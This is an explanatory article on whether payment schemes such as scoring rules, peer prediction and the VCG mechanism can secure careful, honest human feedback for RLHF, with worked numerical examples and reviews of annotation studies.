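# Can payments secure honest human feedback for AI training?

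## What does it take to pay someone for an honest answer?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer pays annotators to compare, rate or write an AI model's outputs, and trains the model towards the outputs they pick in comparisons. The developer sees which response an annotator picked but usually not whether the annotator read either one, and many prompts have no answer key. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules for getting useful behaviour from self-interested people, offers several formulas for paying annotators in this situation. Many come with a proof that honesty is the annotator's best choice, under assumptions about money, the other annotators and what the annotator wants.

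### From a click to a training signal

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of its responses and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a given output. Finally, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but the annotator's job is the same.

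*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. They trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

The usual reward model gives each response a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

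P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average penalty, so every choice shifts them a little, whatever the annotator's reason for making it.

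*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless annotator as a coin flip. Suppose careful readers would choose A over B 80% of the time, but the annotators read only half the pairs they label. A then wins 65% of the comparisons, halfway between 80% and 50%. A reward model that fits those labels exactly puts A ahead by 0.62 points, instead of the 1.39 it would learn from careful labels. No one could detect the carelessness from the labels alone, because careful readers would also split 65 to 35 on a closer pair.

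Lambert puts the price of one human comparison in 2026 at around $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, against less than a cent for a judgment from an AI model. Lambert also finds that AI judgments have not fully replaced human ones. A developer who pays the higher price for human judgments has good reason to care whether a person read the responses.

### What an annotator may hide

An annotator knows the lowest pay they would accept, given the time, the tedium and the pay they could earn elsewhere, but the developer does not. Economists call the problem created by such hidden information about a person adverse selection. If the developer simply asks, every annotator has a reason to name a high figure. A procurement auction removes that reason by basing the winner's pay on somebody else's quote. If three annotators ask for 15, 20 and 30 cents a comparison, the one who asked for 15 gets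 the work and earns 20. *VickreyFeedback* (2024) treats buying data cheaply as a separate task from getting truthful preferences. The separation matters because someone who plans to click at random does almost no work, so they can quote a price near zero and will win an auction decided only on price.

After hiring an annotator, the buyer still needs to learn whether they read the material and what they concluded. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) gives the textbook distinction between adverse selection, which involves hidden information about a person before the interaction, and moral hazard, which involves hidden effort during it. Reading is this kind of effort. The annotator's conclusion is also private information, but it exists only if they did the reading. Two families of payment rules address both problems. Proper scoring rules pay for stated probabilities by comparing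 them with an answer that the buyer knows or will learn. Peer prediction pays for the statistical relation between one person's report and other people's, and needs no known answer.

Both families normally assume that the annotator wants the money and has no stake in what the developer does with the answer. Lehmann (2025) states this assumption in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and contrasts it with the case of a policy adviser who has political beliefs. The adviser may slant their advice to influence the decision, and so needs different incentives.

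Like the adviser, an annotator may care how the finished model behaves. Suppose an annotator mildly prefers cautious answers and, labelling sincerely, picks the cautious one 60% of the time. If they label as though the preference were twice as strong, they pick it 69% of the time, and the trained model moves further their way. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that this incentive to exaggerate has no limit under the standard noisy-choice model when each annotator's share of the labels is the same across prompts. Training then in effect averages the annotators' reported preferences, so an annotator does better by multiplying their true preferences by any factor above one, and better still with a larger factor.

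The classic remedy is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each person for the loss their influence causes the others. Several RLHF proposals build on it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead changes how training combines the feedback, on the grounds that payments are often impractical.

The question a developer asks partly determines whether it needs to worry about annotators' conclusions or their wishes. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgment, annotators who supply independent evidence, and annotators who have some authority to decide how a system behaves because they represent the public. An annotator who is asked "Which best fits company policy?" gives a conclusion, and the designers can overrule it if it is wrong. An annotator who is asked whether the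 system should be able to produce some output at all can be giving their own wish, and the designers have no correct answer to compare it with. "Which do you prefer?" could be a request for either. Paying annotators to agree with each other makes some sense for a question of fact, but it is perverse when they represent a divided public, because they ought to disagree.

### What counts as honest

A payment rule is the published formula that uses people's reports to determine how much each person is paid or charged. One example is "fifty cents per comparison, whatever the answer". Another is "thirty cents, plus a bonus if a second annotator picks the same response".

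An annotator's signal is what they privately see or conclude after examining a task, such as that response B cites a court case that does not exist. An honest report states this signal, but it can still be wrong because signals are noisy. An annotator who never examined the task has no signal to report, so a payment rule has to make it worthwhile both to examine the task and to report the signal honestly.

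People may also hold fewer opinions than the theory assumes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from cues in the wording. In the paper, removing highly inconsistent annotators from RLHF data flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Payment can compensate people for the effort of forming a view, but it cannot bring out a view they do not have.

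To predict how people will respond to a payment rule, theorists usually assume quasi-linear utility. This means a person's welfare is the value they place on the outcome, plus any money they receive or minus any they pay, with each dollar counting the same. An annotator who values a more cautious model at $5 and pays $2 towards getting it comes out $3 ahead. Individual rationality is the condition that an honest participant does not expect to lose by taking part. A fee of 15 cents for a comparison that takes 20 cents' worth of careful reading violates this condition, so a careful annotator should decline the job.

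Theorists use two main standards for whether a rule gives people a reason to be honest. A rule is dominant-strategy truthful if honesty is a best choice whatever the others report, so nobody has to guess what the others will do. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining people's preferences, illustrates this with a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose four people bid their true values of 2, 6, 4 and 1. The bidder at 6 wins and pays 4. Bidding 5 would not have helped, since the price would still be 4, and bidding 3 would have meant losing an item worth 6 to them that they could have bought for 4. The bidder at 4 could have won by bidding 7, but would then have paid 6 for something worth 4 to them.

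The weaker standard is a truthful equilibrium, also called a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, in which honesty is a best choice provided the others are honest too. For example, suppose an annotator earns a bonus for matching another annotator. If the other reads carefully and reports sincerely, doing the same can be the best way to earn the bonus, but if the other always picks the left-hand response, the best way is to pick it too. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for answers that nobody can verify and found that many are truthful in this conditional sense, but that the evidence for their effect on real people is limited and generally weak.

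### A comparison that costs 20 cents to read

A payment rule has to make careful work worth the annotator's effort. Suppose an annotator sees two responses to a prompt, one better than the other. Reading carefully costs the annotator 20 cents in time and effort, and an annotator who does so picks the better response 80% of the time, compared with 50% for one who clicks at random at no cost.

Suppose the developer pays a flat 50 cents per comparison.

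| What the annotator does | Pay | Cost of effort | Left over | Chance of picking the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 50 cents | 20 cents | 30 cents | 80% |
| Clicks at random | 50 cents | 0 | 50 cents | 50% |

Clicking without reading leaves the annotator 20 cents better off. Higher flat pay may attract more applicants, but it doesn't change this gap, because the pay doesn't depend on the answer. At $5, the careful reader nets $4.80 and the clicker $5. Lehmann makes the general point that if obtaining the information takes any effort and the payment is unconditional, making that effort is irrational for someone who cares only about the reward. To change the annotator's choice, expected pay has to be at least 20 cents higher for reading than for clicking.

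An alternative is to pay annotators a share in the finished model's success, but people who split the value of a joint product each put in all of their own effort and receive only a fraction of the value it adds. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in 1982, and *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* sets it out. Suppose one careful comparison takes 20 cents' worth of an annotator's effort and makes the model worth $1 more. If 40 annotators share the gains equally, the one who did the work gets back 2.5 cents.

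Under flat pay, only conscience or fear of dismissal gives annotators a reason to be careful. Fear can work in principle. If the job is worth $200 to an annotator and a random click adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing it, the click has an expected cost of 20 cents, just enough to cancel the gain. But the developer has to be able to tell annotators who click at random from those who read. Liu and colleagues calculated how many of an annotator's labels an expert would have to inspect to do that, under assumptions generous to the expert. For three of the four preference datasets they examined, the number was between 100 and 500, largely because most of the pairs were close calls on which careful people also differ. For an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week, that means checking a good part of the week's work, and a company that could afford that much expert time could have the experts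 do the labelling instead.

That leaves conscience as a reason to read carefully. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes current annotation as relying on an honor code or cumbersome expert checks. Many annotators presumably do read carefully because that is the job they agreed to do. The example deliberately leaves them out because they need no special payment rule.

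### Four tests for a payment rule

A developer with a fixed budget wants to know the total cost in advance. This is easy with flat pay, since 10,000 comparisons at 50 cents each cost $5,000. If pay depends on the answers, the total is harder to predict, and the bonus needed to make careful work worthwhile may exceed what the developer can spend. VCG can also strain a budget because, according to Stanford, its payments can bring in little or no revenue, and in complex settings the organiser may even have to put in money.

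Collusion is a threat because the proofs usually consider one person deviating alone, and annotators who share a group chat can deviate together. Under a matching bonus, they can all agree to pick the left-hand response without reading and collect the bonus every time. One person with several accounts can do the same alone. Stanford lists both collusion and false identities among the weaknesses of VCG.

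Another assumption is that every dollar counts the same. Many people would take a certain 45 cents over an even chance of a dollar, although the gamble pays 50 cents on average. Rules that reward honesty usually rely on uncertain payments, so a dislike of risk can change which report looks best. According to Lehmann, even proper scoring rules make honesty a dominant strategy only for people who are indifferent to risk. Liu and colleagues assume in their model of annotation that annotators are risk-averse, citing experimental evidence that people generally are.

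The hardest condition is that nobody may be able to verify the answer. In the 20-cent example, one response is better by stipulation, but a developer looking at two plausible replies to a request for advice may be unable to tell which is better. The developer can't work backwards from the finished model either, because, as Liu and colleagues note, training mixes data from many sources, some of it from AI. Disagreement between annotators is also poor evidence, because the labels alone don't distinguish a careless click from a sincere difference of opinion. Even the contractors whom Ouyang and colleagues had screened and trained agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons.

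## How reliable is the feedback that AI developers buy today?

AI developers buy feedback from their own staff, from contractors recruited by specialist firms, and from crowd workers on online platforms. Buyers commonly test annotators before hiring them, mix test questions with real ones, and stop sending work to people who do badly. These checks catch some carelessness but are much worse at distinguishing it from honest disagreement. Annotators who pass them still contradict themselves.

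### Who does the work and what it pays

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) reports that major AI companies employ teams of full-time annotators. Other work goes through firms such as Mercor, a startup that recruits professionals and sells training data to AI companies. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Mercor paid 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. Fortune (2026) reported that the contractors have no set hours, with some working 10 hours a week and others 40 or more, on projects that last weeks or months.

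Advertised pay for AI training work varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's daily count, listed 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the best-paying platform advertised $300 an hour and the worst-paying $24. Workers can earn less than the advertised rate because some of their work is unpaid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South who worked an average of 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them without pay. At that ratio, an advertised $10 an hour comes to about $6.50.

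People paid by the hour are still tempted to be careless because it saves mental effort, but they don't earn more by clicking faster, as people paid per comparison do.

The threat of dismissal also matters less when the job is less worth keeping. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) describes how Mercor ended a project with thousands of workers in November 2025, then offered them a new one at $16 an hour instead of $21. A contractor who expects the project to end anyway has less reason to fear losing it over a few random clicks.

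### Screening, test questions and bans

Coyne contrasts how two AI laboratories selected annotators for papers published in 2022. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers compared applicants' answers with their own and generally turned away those who agreed less than 75% of the time. They also used a shared chat room to answer annotators' questions about difficult cases. Anthropic's researchers chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, did not filter them by agreement, and banned a small number whose work was very poor.

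Academic buyers often rely on a platform's records. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of AI-assisted annotation, recruited people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and accepted only those with approval ratings of at least 95%. It paid $12 an hour and included four test questions on which earlier annotators had strongly agreed. Buyers can also use such gold questions, whose answers they already trust, to set pay, as discussed later.

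Screening out bad work after it is done can be expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares how well people and language models work out whether "they" refers to one person or several. The researchers discarded the work of 23 of their 41 crowd workers for inattention or poor quality. They still had to pay all 41, so the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. This task had correct answers, which made bad work easier to spot than it would be if workers were comparing two pieces of advice.

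The rules can be hard for workers to understand. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union and advocacy report on US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and loss of access to work among the workers' problems. If people can't tell what triggers a penalty, it gives them little reason to read more carefully.

Some feedback comes from unpaid users. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Cai and Li point out that these users know their own question best but have no incentive to choose carefully, and that the company can't insert test questions into their conversations. They propose drawing the two responses from a stronger and a weaker model. If careful users pick the stronger model's answer 70% of the time, someone who picks it 50% of the time is probably clicking at random. But a user who sincerely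 prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look just as careless.

### Why the finished model cannot grade an annotator

Judging annotators by how well the trained model performs would be simpler than these checks, but it would reveal almost nothing about any one person. Noisier labels do tend to produce worse models, but each annotator's labels are mixed with data from many other sources. Liu and colleagues add that developers evaluate the model on dozens of measures, long after the annotator did the work, and that nobody knows exactly how much a given drop in label quality should change any of these measures.

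The effect of one careless annotator is also hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose 40 annotators contribute equally, and careful readers choose the better response 80% of the time. If one of the 40 reads only half the pairs and guesses on the rest, the pooled rate falls from 80% to 79.6%. A reward model that fits the labels exactly then scores the better response 1.36 points higher than the other, instead of 1.39. In a set of 10,000 labels, chance alone typically moves the pooled rate by about the same 0.4 percentage points.

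In principle, a developer could train a second model without one annotator's labels and compare the two models. This would take an extra training run for every annotator, and the developer would still have to distinguish a tiny difference from the random variation between runs.

### Four faults that look alike

A label can mislead a developer for four quite different reasons, and payment has a different chance of curing each.

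| Fault | Example | What payment could do |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | An annotator clicks without reading. | Make reading worth the effort. |
| Deliberate distortion | An annotator mildly prefers cautious answers but always picks them, to push the model further. | Charge for influence, or make false reports costly. |
| Sincere disagreement | Two careful readers differ because one values brevity and the other detail. | Nothing, since neither has done anything wrong. A bonus for agreement could make one of them lie. |
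| No settled preference | An annotator scores the same greeting 10 on one occasion and 100 on another. | Pay for time to think, but not supply a view. |

Low effort is the best-documented problem, and chatbots have given it a new form. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work platform, to summarize extracts from medical papers. Using keystroke records and software trained to recognize ChatGPT's prose, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small and dates from 2023, and summarizing is the kind of task people hand to chatbots. The figure can't be carried over to preference data, where covert use would be harder to detect because an annotator who only picks A or B leaves no prose to examine. If several annotators consult the same chatbot, they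 may look reliable because their answers match.

In theory, annotators have a clear motive to distort their feedback deliberately, but the evidence that paid annotators do so is much weaker. Hao and Duan (2024) model annotators who misreport their preferences to sway the combined result. Liu and colleagues cite that work, but they leave such misreporting out of their own model and treat bad labels as random. That seems a reasonable first guess for contractors who want to finish their shift, but a poor one for people who care how an AI discusses religion or abortion.

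### What an agreement rate can and cannot show

Buyers often measure quality by how often annotators agree. Two people choosing at random would agree on 50% of comparisons. In 2022, the InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al.) reported the same year that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers only about 63% of the time. Liu and colleagues cite several studies that put the share of noisy labels above 20% in many preference datasets.

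None of these figures shows whether annotators disagree because the choices are close or because they aren't reading carefully. If annotators read everything, but only 45% of the pairs have an obvious winner and the other 55% divide careful people evenly, any two annotators will agree about 72.5% of the time. They will also agree about 72.5% of the time if every pair has an obvious winner but each annotator reads only 67% of the pairs and flips a coin for the rest. Better incentives could greatly improve the feedback in the second case but not in the first, where annotators already read everything.

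Training often discards even the fact that people disagreed. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) note that existing methods typically treat a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote. Their method estimates each annotator's reliability from the pattern of everyone's labels, then gives contested pairs less weight in training. A pair on which reliable annotators split evenly gets half the maximum weight. The method is sensible if the minority made mistakes, but if they have different values, it can score them as unreliable for expressing those values.

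Asking the same person twice avoids some of this trouble. Liu and colleagues propose hiding duplicate comparisons in an annotator's work and checking whether the two answers match. In their model,

P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where η is the share of pairs the annotator treats carefully and δ is the chance that even a careful annotator ends up guessing the second time. If δ is 0.1, someone who reads everything will match themselves 95% of the time and someone who reads 67% of the pairs will do so about 80% of the time. No expert has to judge the responses, and an annotator with unusual tastes can still get a perfect score.

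The formula's weakness is that it assumes careless people answer at random. Someone who always picks the longer response without reading either one will be perfectly consistent, so a bonus for consistency would reward this shortcut as well as careful reading.

### People who contradict themselves

Repeat tests also reveal annotators who may be trying hard but have no stable view to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers need to establish whether answers reflect preferences before they decide how to combine them. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but are concerned about harder questions, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

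Annotators often score similar items differently. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart, on a 100-point scale, to 56.4% of the similar pairs they rated. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, the median was 36.7%. One annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version.

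To understand the contradictions, the researchers examined 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person had given widely different scores to an identical exchange. They judged that 25 involved content nobody would have a real preference about, such as a routine greeting, and 14 involved a preference formed on the spot. Four seemed to reflect a misunderstanding of the task, and one seemed to reflect a genuine but unsettled opinion. These are the researchers' interpretations of a small set chosen for inconsistency, so the proportions don't show how common each problem is in RLHF data generally.

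Ghafouri and colleagues tested how annotators' inconsistency affects majority verdicts. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings, so a ratio well below one meant that the annotator treated related prompts alike. They then split the annotators at the median ratio and repeatedly drew five people per prompt, calling a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50.

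In PluriHarms, which has 150 prompts, using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the majority label on 17 prompts (about 11%) compared with draws from all the annotators. Using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The paper's headline figure of 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts.

In Ghafouri and colleagues' detailed analysis, the consistent half rated prompts as more harmful than the inconsistent half did, by an average of 13.19 points. They also write that filtering shifts the mean by over 13 points, but if the halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, dropping the inconsistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

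The filter is also flawed because it compares ratings of different prompts on the same theme. An annotator who thinks carefully about each case may rate one privacy question 10 and another 90, and so look inconsistent, while one who rates everything about privacy as harmful will look consistent. This could explain some of the link between consistency and severity, and it is a reason to be wary of paying people according to such a score.

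The direct contradictions are harder to dismiss. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that demographic and psychological traits barely predict who will be inconsistent, so a developer can't solve the problem by selecting annotators for those traits. They suggest repeating 5% of the items, which would add $250 to a $5,000 job at 50 cents a label, and letting people answer "unsure" without a penalty. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting the data this way produces a better reward model.

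### What "honest" means depends on the job

Annotators may sometimes disagree because they are answering different questions. Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller is safe to take in a day. Response A gives the correct dose, while response B declines to answer and suggests asking a pharmacist. An annotator thinks A is better, but knows that the developer's policy favours B and suspects that most of the public would also choose B.

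If the annotator's job is to extend the designers' judgment, the honest choice is B, because the designers want to know what they would have picked themselves. If the job is to give evidence about which response contains accurate information, the honest choice is A. If the job is to give evidence about public opinion, the honest choice is B. If the annotator sits on a representative panel with authority over what the system may do, the honest choice is A, and the designers have no right to mark it wrong.

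Coyne shows that the right checks on annotators depend on their role. Annotators who extend the designers' judgment can be tested on questions the designers have already answered. Agreement between annotators is informative for that role and when annotators provide evidence about facts. Neither check suits a panel meant to reflect a divided public. The panel must also be chosen at random or otherwise made representative, since an individual annotator has no special right to decide how a model behaves.

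Real instructions often leave the annotator's role unclear. The InstructGPT annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne observes that this doesn't specify whether they should apply company policy, their own understanding or the community's standards. He thinks such instructions may partly explain low agreement rates. If so, clearer instructions would remove some of the disagreement without any change in pay.

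Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and deciding the annotator's role for each. A developer could then check judgments of accuracy against a trusted source and pay annotators based on the result. Questions about what the system should be allowed to say would need a different payment rule.

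## How does VCG produce honest reports, and about what?

When people want different things from a shared model, the developer has no correct answer to check their reports against, but the VCG mechanism doesn't need one. Each participant states how much every possible outcome is worth to them. The organiser picks the outcome with the highest total and charges each participant for the loss their report causes the others, so nobody gains by overstating or understating these values. But VCG secures honesty only about a participant's own stake in the outcome, and a person hired to compare AI responses may not have one.

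### Three groups, two models

Suppose three groups have to share one model, and the developer can supply either model A or model B. The table shows what each model is worth to each group, in thousands of dollars.

| | Worth of A | Worth of B | Charge when A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 5 |

If everyone reports honestly, A wins by 6 to 5. Without group 1, B would have won, and groups 2 and 3 would have gained 5 between them. They get nothing from A, so group 1 pays 5 and has a net gain of 1. Groups 2 and 3 pay nothing, because A would have won without either of them.

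The number group 1 reports determines whether A wins but not how much group 1 pays. Group 1 would still pay 5 if it had claimed A was worth 7 or 700. If it had claimed less than 5 to get a lower price, B would have won and group 1 would have lost its gain of 1.

Now suppose group 2 claims that B is worth 8 to it. B wins by 9 to 6. Without group 2, the other groups would have had A, worth 6 to them. With B they get only 1, so group 2 pays the difference, 5, for something worth 4 to it. It would have done better to tell the truth and pay nothing. Without the charge, the false claim would have won group 2 its favourite model, and group 1 would have had every reason to exaggerate in response.

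The general proof is short. Let v_i(x) be what outcome x is truly worth to participant i, and let b_i(x) be what i reports. VCG picks the outcome x* with the highest total of reported values. Participant i's welfare is the true value of x* minus the charge, which works out as

v_i(x*) + Σ_{j≠i} b_j(x*) − max_x Σ_{j≠i} b_j(x)

The last term is the most the others could have had without i. It depends only on their reports, so i can't change it. The best outcome for i is therefore the one with the highest sum of i's true value and the others' reported values. VCG maximizes the same sum, but with i's reported value in place of the true one. If i reports truthfully, VCG picks the outcome that is best for i, and a false report can't get i a better one.

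The argument holds whatever the others report, so honesty is a dominant strategy. Honest participants also can't lose by taking part if no outcome is worth less than zero to them. The proof assumes that every dollar counts the same and that participants don't collude. Later sections discuss the problems with both assumptions.

### Hospitals that share a language model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, adapt VCG to the training of a language model. They imagine a company that trains one model for several groups, such as the departments of a firm or the hospitals of a city, because a separate model for each would cost too much. Each group submits its size and a reward model. The company then looks for the model that maximizes

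Σ (group size × average reward the group gives the model's output) − penalty

where the penalty grows as the model moves away from the one the company started with.

Sun and colleagues prove that without charges, groups usually gain by lying. A group that sees some value in its least favourite output can report that it sees none, which makes the trained model less likely to produce that output. This helps the group whatever the other groups report. If the group already gives its least favourite output a zero, some other false report will help it under a condition that the researchers argue is very likely to hold. The exception is a group that likes every output equally, which does equally well with any report.

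A small example shows how far a group can move the model in its favor by misreporting. Suppose two groups, each with one member, score two possible replies, X and Y. The starting model gives each reply half the time. Group 1 values X at 1 and Y at 0.5, and group 2 values them the other way round. The penalty is half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If both groups report honestly, their preferences cancel out and the trained model still gives each reply half the time. If group 1 falsely scores Y at 0, the trained model gives X 73% of the time.

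| Group 1's score for Y | Model gives X | Value to group 1 | Charge | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 50% | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| 0 (false) | 73% | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

Without a charge, group 1 gains 0.12 by lying, at group 2's expense. With the charge, it loses 0.06.

The ordinary VCG formula does not include the penalty, so Sun and colleagues count it as if it were another participant's score. Each group pays the difference between two scores for everyone else, both including the penalty. The first is the best score the company could have achieved if the group had not taken part, and the second is the score from the model the company actually trains. With this charge, reporting both preferences and group size honestly is a dominant strategy, and an honest group never loses by taking part.

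The charge is never negative, so groups may pay but never receive money. Sun and colleagues also show that, with commonly used penalties, any other truthful charge for the same training rule differs from this one only by an amount that the group's own report can't affect. The company could therefore give every group a fixed discount, but it couldn't reduce the extra charge for exaggerating without giving up truthfulness. The method also requires a training goal that adds up the groups' interests, so it doesn't work for one that maximizes the welfare of the worst-off group.

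The model treats one point of reward as worth one unit of money to every member of every group, but in practice a company would have to set a price per point. If group 1 in the example values a point at twice that price, the lie is worth 0.23 to it and adds only 0.17 to its bill, so it gains by lying.

Reward models are also imperfect, and a company can only estimate how much a group likes a model by sampling its output. Sun and colleagues show that if no reward score is off by more than ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its preferences. If a group has 100 members and its scores run from 0 to 1 and are accurate to within 0.01, it can gain at most 2 points, compared with the 100 points a perfect model would be worth to it. If working out a profitable lie takes staff time, the group may not bother for so small a gain.

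The larger expense is computing the charges. To find out what the others would have had without a given group, the company has to train a model without it. Ten groups would need eleven training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

- The company can use the intermediate versions that it saves during the main training run and take the one that suits the other groups best. This needs no extra training, and the charge still can't be negative. But a group's report affects which versions exist, so honesty is no longer guaranteed to be best, although the researchers think the effect would be hard to exploit.
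- It can train a model without the group but stop early. Honesty remains a dominant strategy because the group has no influence over that model. The half-trained model may serve the others worse than the finished one does, however, and the company would then owe the group money.

The researchers tested the full charge in simulations with Llama-2 7B, a language model released by Meta in 2023. Reward models stood in for two groups, and no people took part. In the first task, the groups shared a chatbot, and one reward model scored its answers for harmlessness while the other scored them for humor. In the second, the reward models scored summaries of Reddit posts, one for faithfulness and the other for overall quality. The researchers assigned the groups made-up sizes of 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. To reduce training, they blended models trained for each goal and chose the best blend from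 a fixed list.

The simulations tested two lies: overstating the group's size, and exaggerating its differences with the other group. Both gave the lying group a model it liked better, but in every case the charge exceeded the gain. That result was almost guaranteed, because the VCG proof applies directly to a choice from a fixed list. The simulations do show that crude lies can shift a real language model in the liar's favour. Simulations of this kind can't show whether a hospital administrator would understand the charge, believe in it and report honestly.

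Park, Liu and colleagues had proposed a similar charge for individual annotators a little earlier, in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024). Their annotators state probabilities instead of picking a winner. In one example, an annotator gives the first of two answers a 60% chance of being better, and all the others give it 20%. One of the paper's rules for combining opinions takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If everyone reports honestly, the combined probability for the first answer is 33%. If the lone annotator claims 87%, it rises to 60%, the annotator's true opinion.

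Park and colleagues propose charging annotators for moving the result away from what the others want. They acknowledge that developers don't generally charge annotators for giving feedback, and suggest that a government could do it through taxes or that a large AI company could use "negative" payments. Their experiments don't test the charge.

### Working out stakes from comparisons

A hospital may be able to build a reward model, but most people can't put a dollar value on an outcome. They find it easier to say which of two options they prefer. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) starts from such comparisons. In its setting, an organiser has to divide a burden among people who each know their own costs.

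The organiser first uses a statistical method called D-optimal design to choose the pairs of options that will reveal the most about a person's costs. It then fits a cost formula to each person's answers, using the same logistic curve that RLHF uses to fit a reward model. Finally, it uses the fitted costs to choose an outcome and calculate VCG payments. Each person's formula depends only on their own answers, so the usual proof that VCG makes honest reporting optimal still holds, except for the error in the estimates.

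That error limits what a liar can gain. With high probability, the gain is at most proportional to

d × √(log(1/δ) / K)

where K is the number of comparisons each person answers, d is the number of unknown quantities in their cost formula and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Asking four times as many questions halves the limit. An honest person may lose up to the same amount by taking part, because the organiser may underestimate their costs. If the organiser repeats the process over T rounds, the average gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/3), so it takes a thousand times as many rounds to cut it to a tenth.

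Landolt and colleagues tried the method on a simulated electricity market, in which households adjust their heating and cooling to free up 15 kilowatt-hours for the grid. The households bear a cost rather than receive a benefit, so VCG pays each one what its contribution saves the others. The baseline was a pay-as-bid rule, which pays each household its own estimated cost. One household answered 1,000 comparisons as though its costs were higher or lower than they were. The table gives its largest gain in any run, in the simulation's units of utility.

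| How the household distorted its cost parameters | Pay-as-bid | VCG |
|---|---|---|
| Understated by 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| Understated by 0.1 | −0.14 | +0.01 |
| Overstated by 0.1 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| Overstated by 0.2 | +0.22 | +0.01 |

The true parameters ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so these were large lies, yet under VCG they gained the liar almost nothing. But a thousand comparisons is a lot to ask of a household, and this version of the model ignores the effort of answering them. The costs and answers were simulated, and Landolt and colleagues list a test with real preference data as future work.

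### What a hired annotator would report

Suppose a contractor compares two responses and doesn't care how the finished model behaves. Their honest VCG report is that every outcome is worth the same to them, and they are charged nothing for it. They can write this report without opening the task. Reading the responses costs them 20 cents in the running example, and VCG pays them nothing for doing it. If they do read, they may learn that response B cites a court case that does not exist, but the VCG report covers only what each outcome is worth to them.

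A contractor with a small stake in which model gets trained still gains little from reporting accurately. Suppose a better model would be worth $1 to the contractor, and their report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding which model the developer trains. Even a perfect report is then worth at most a tenth of a cent to them.

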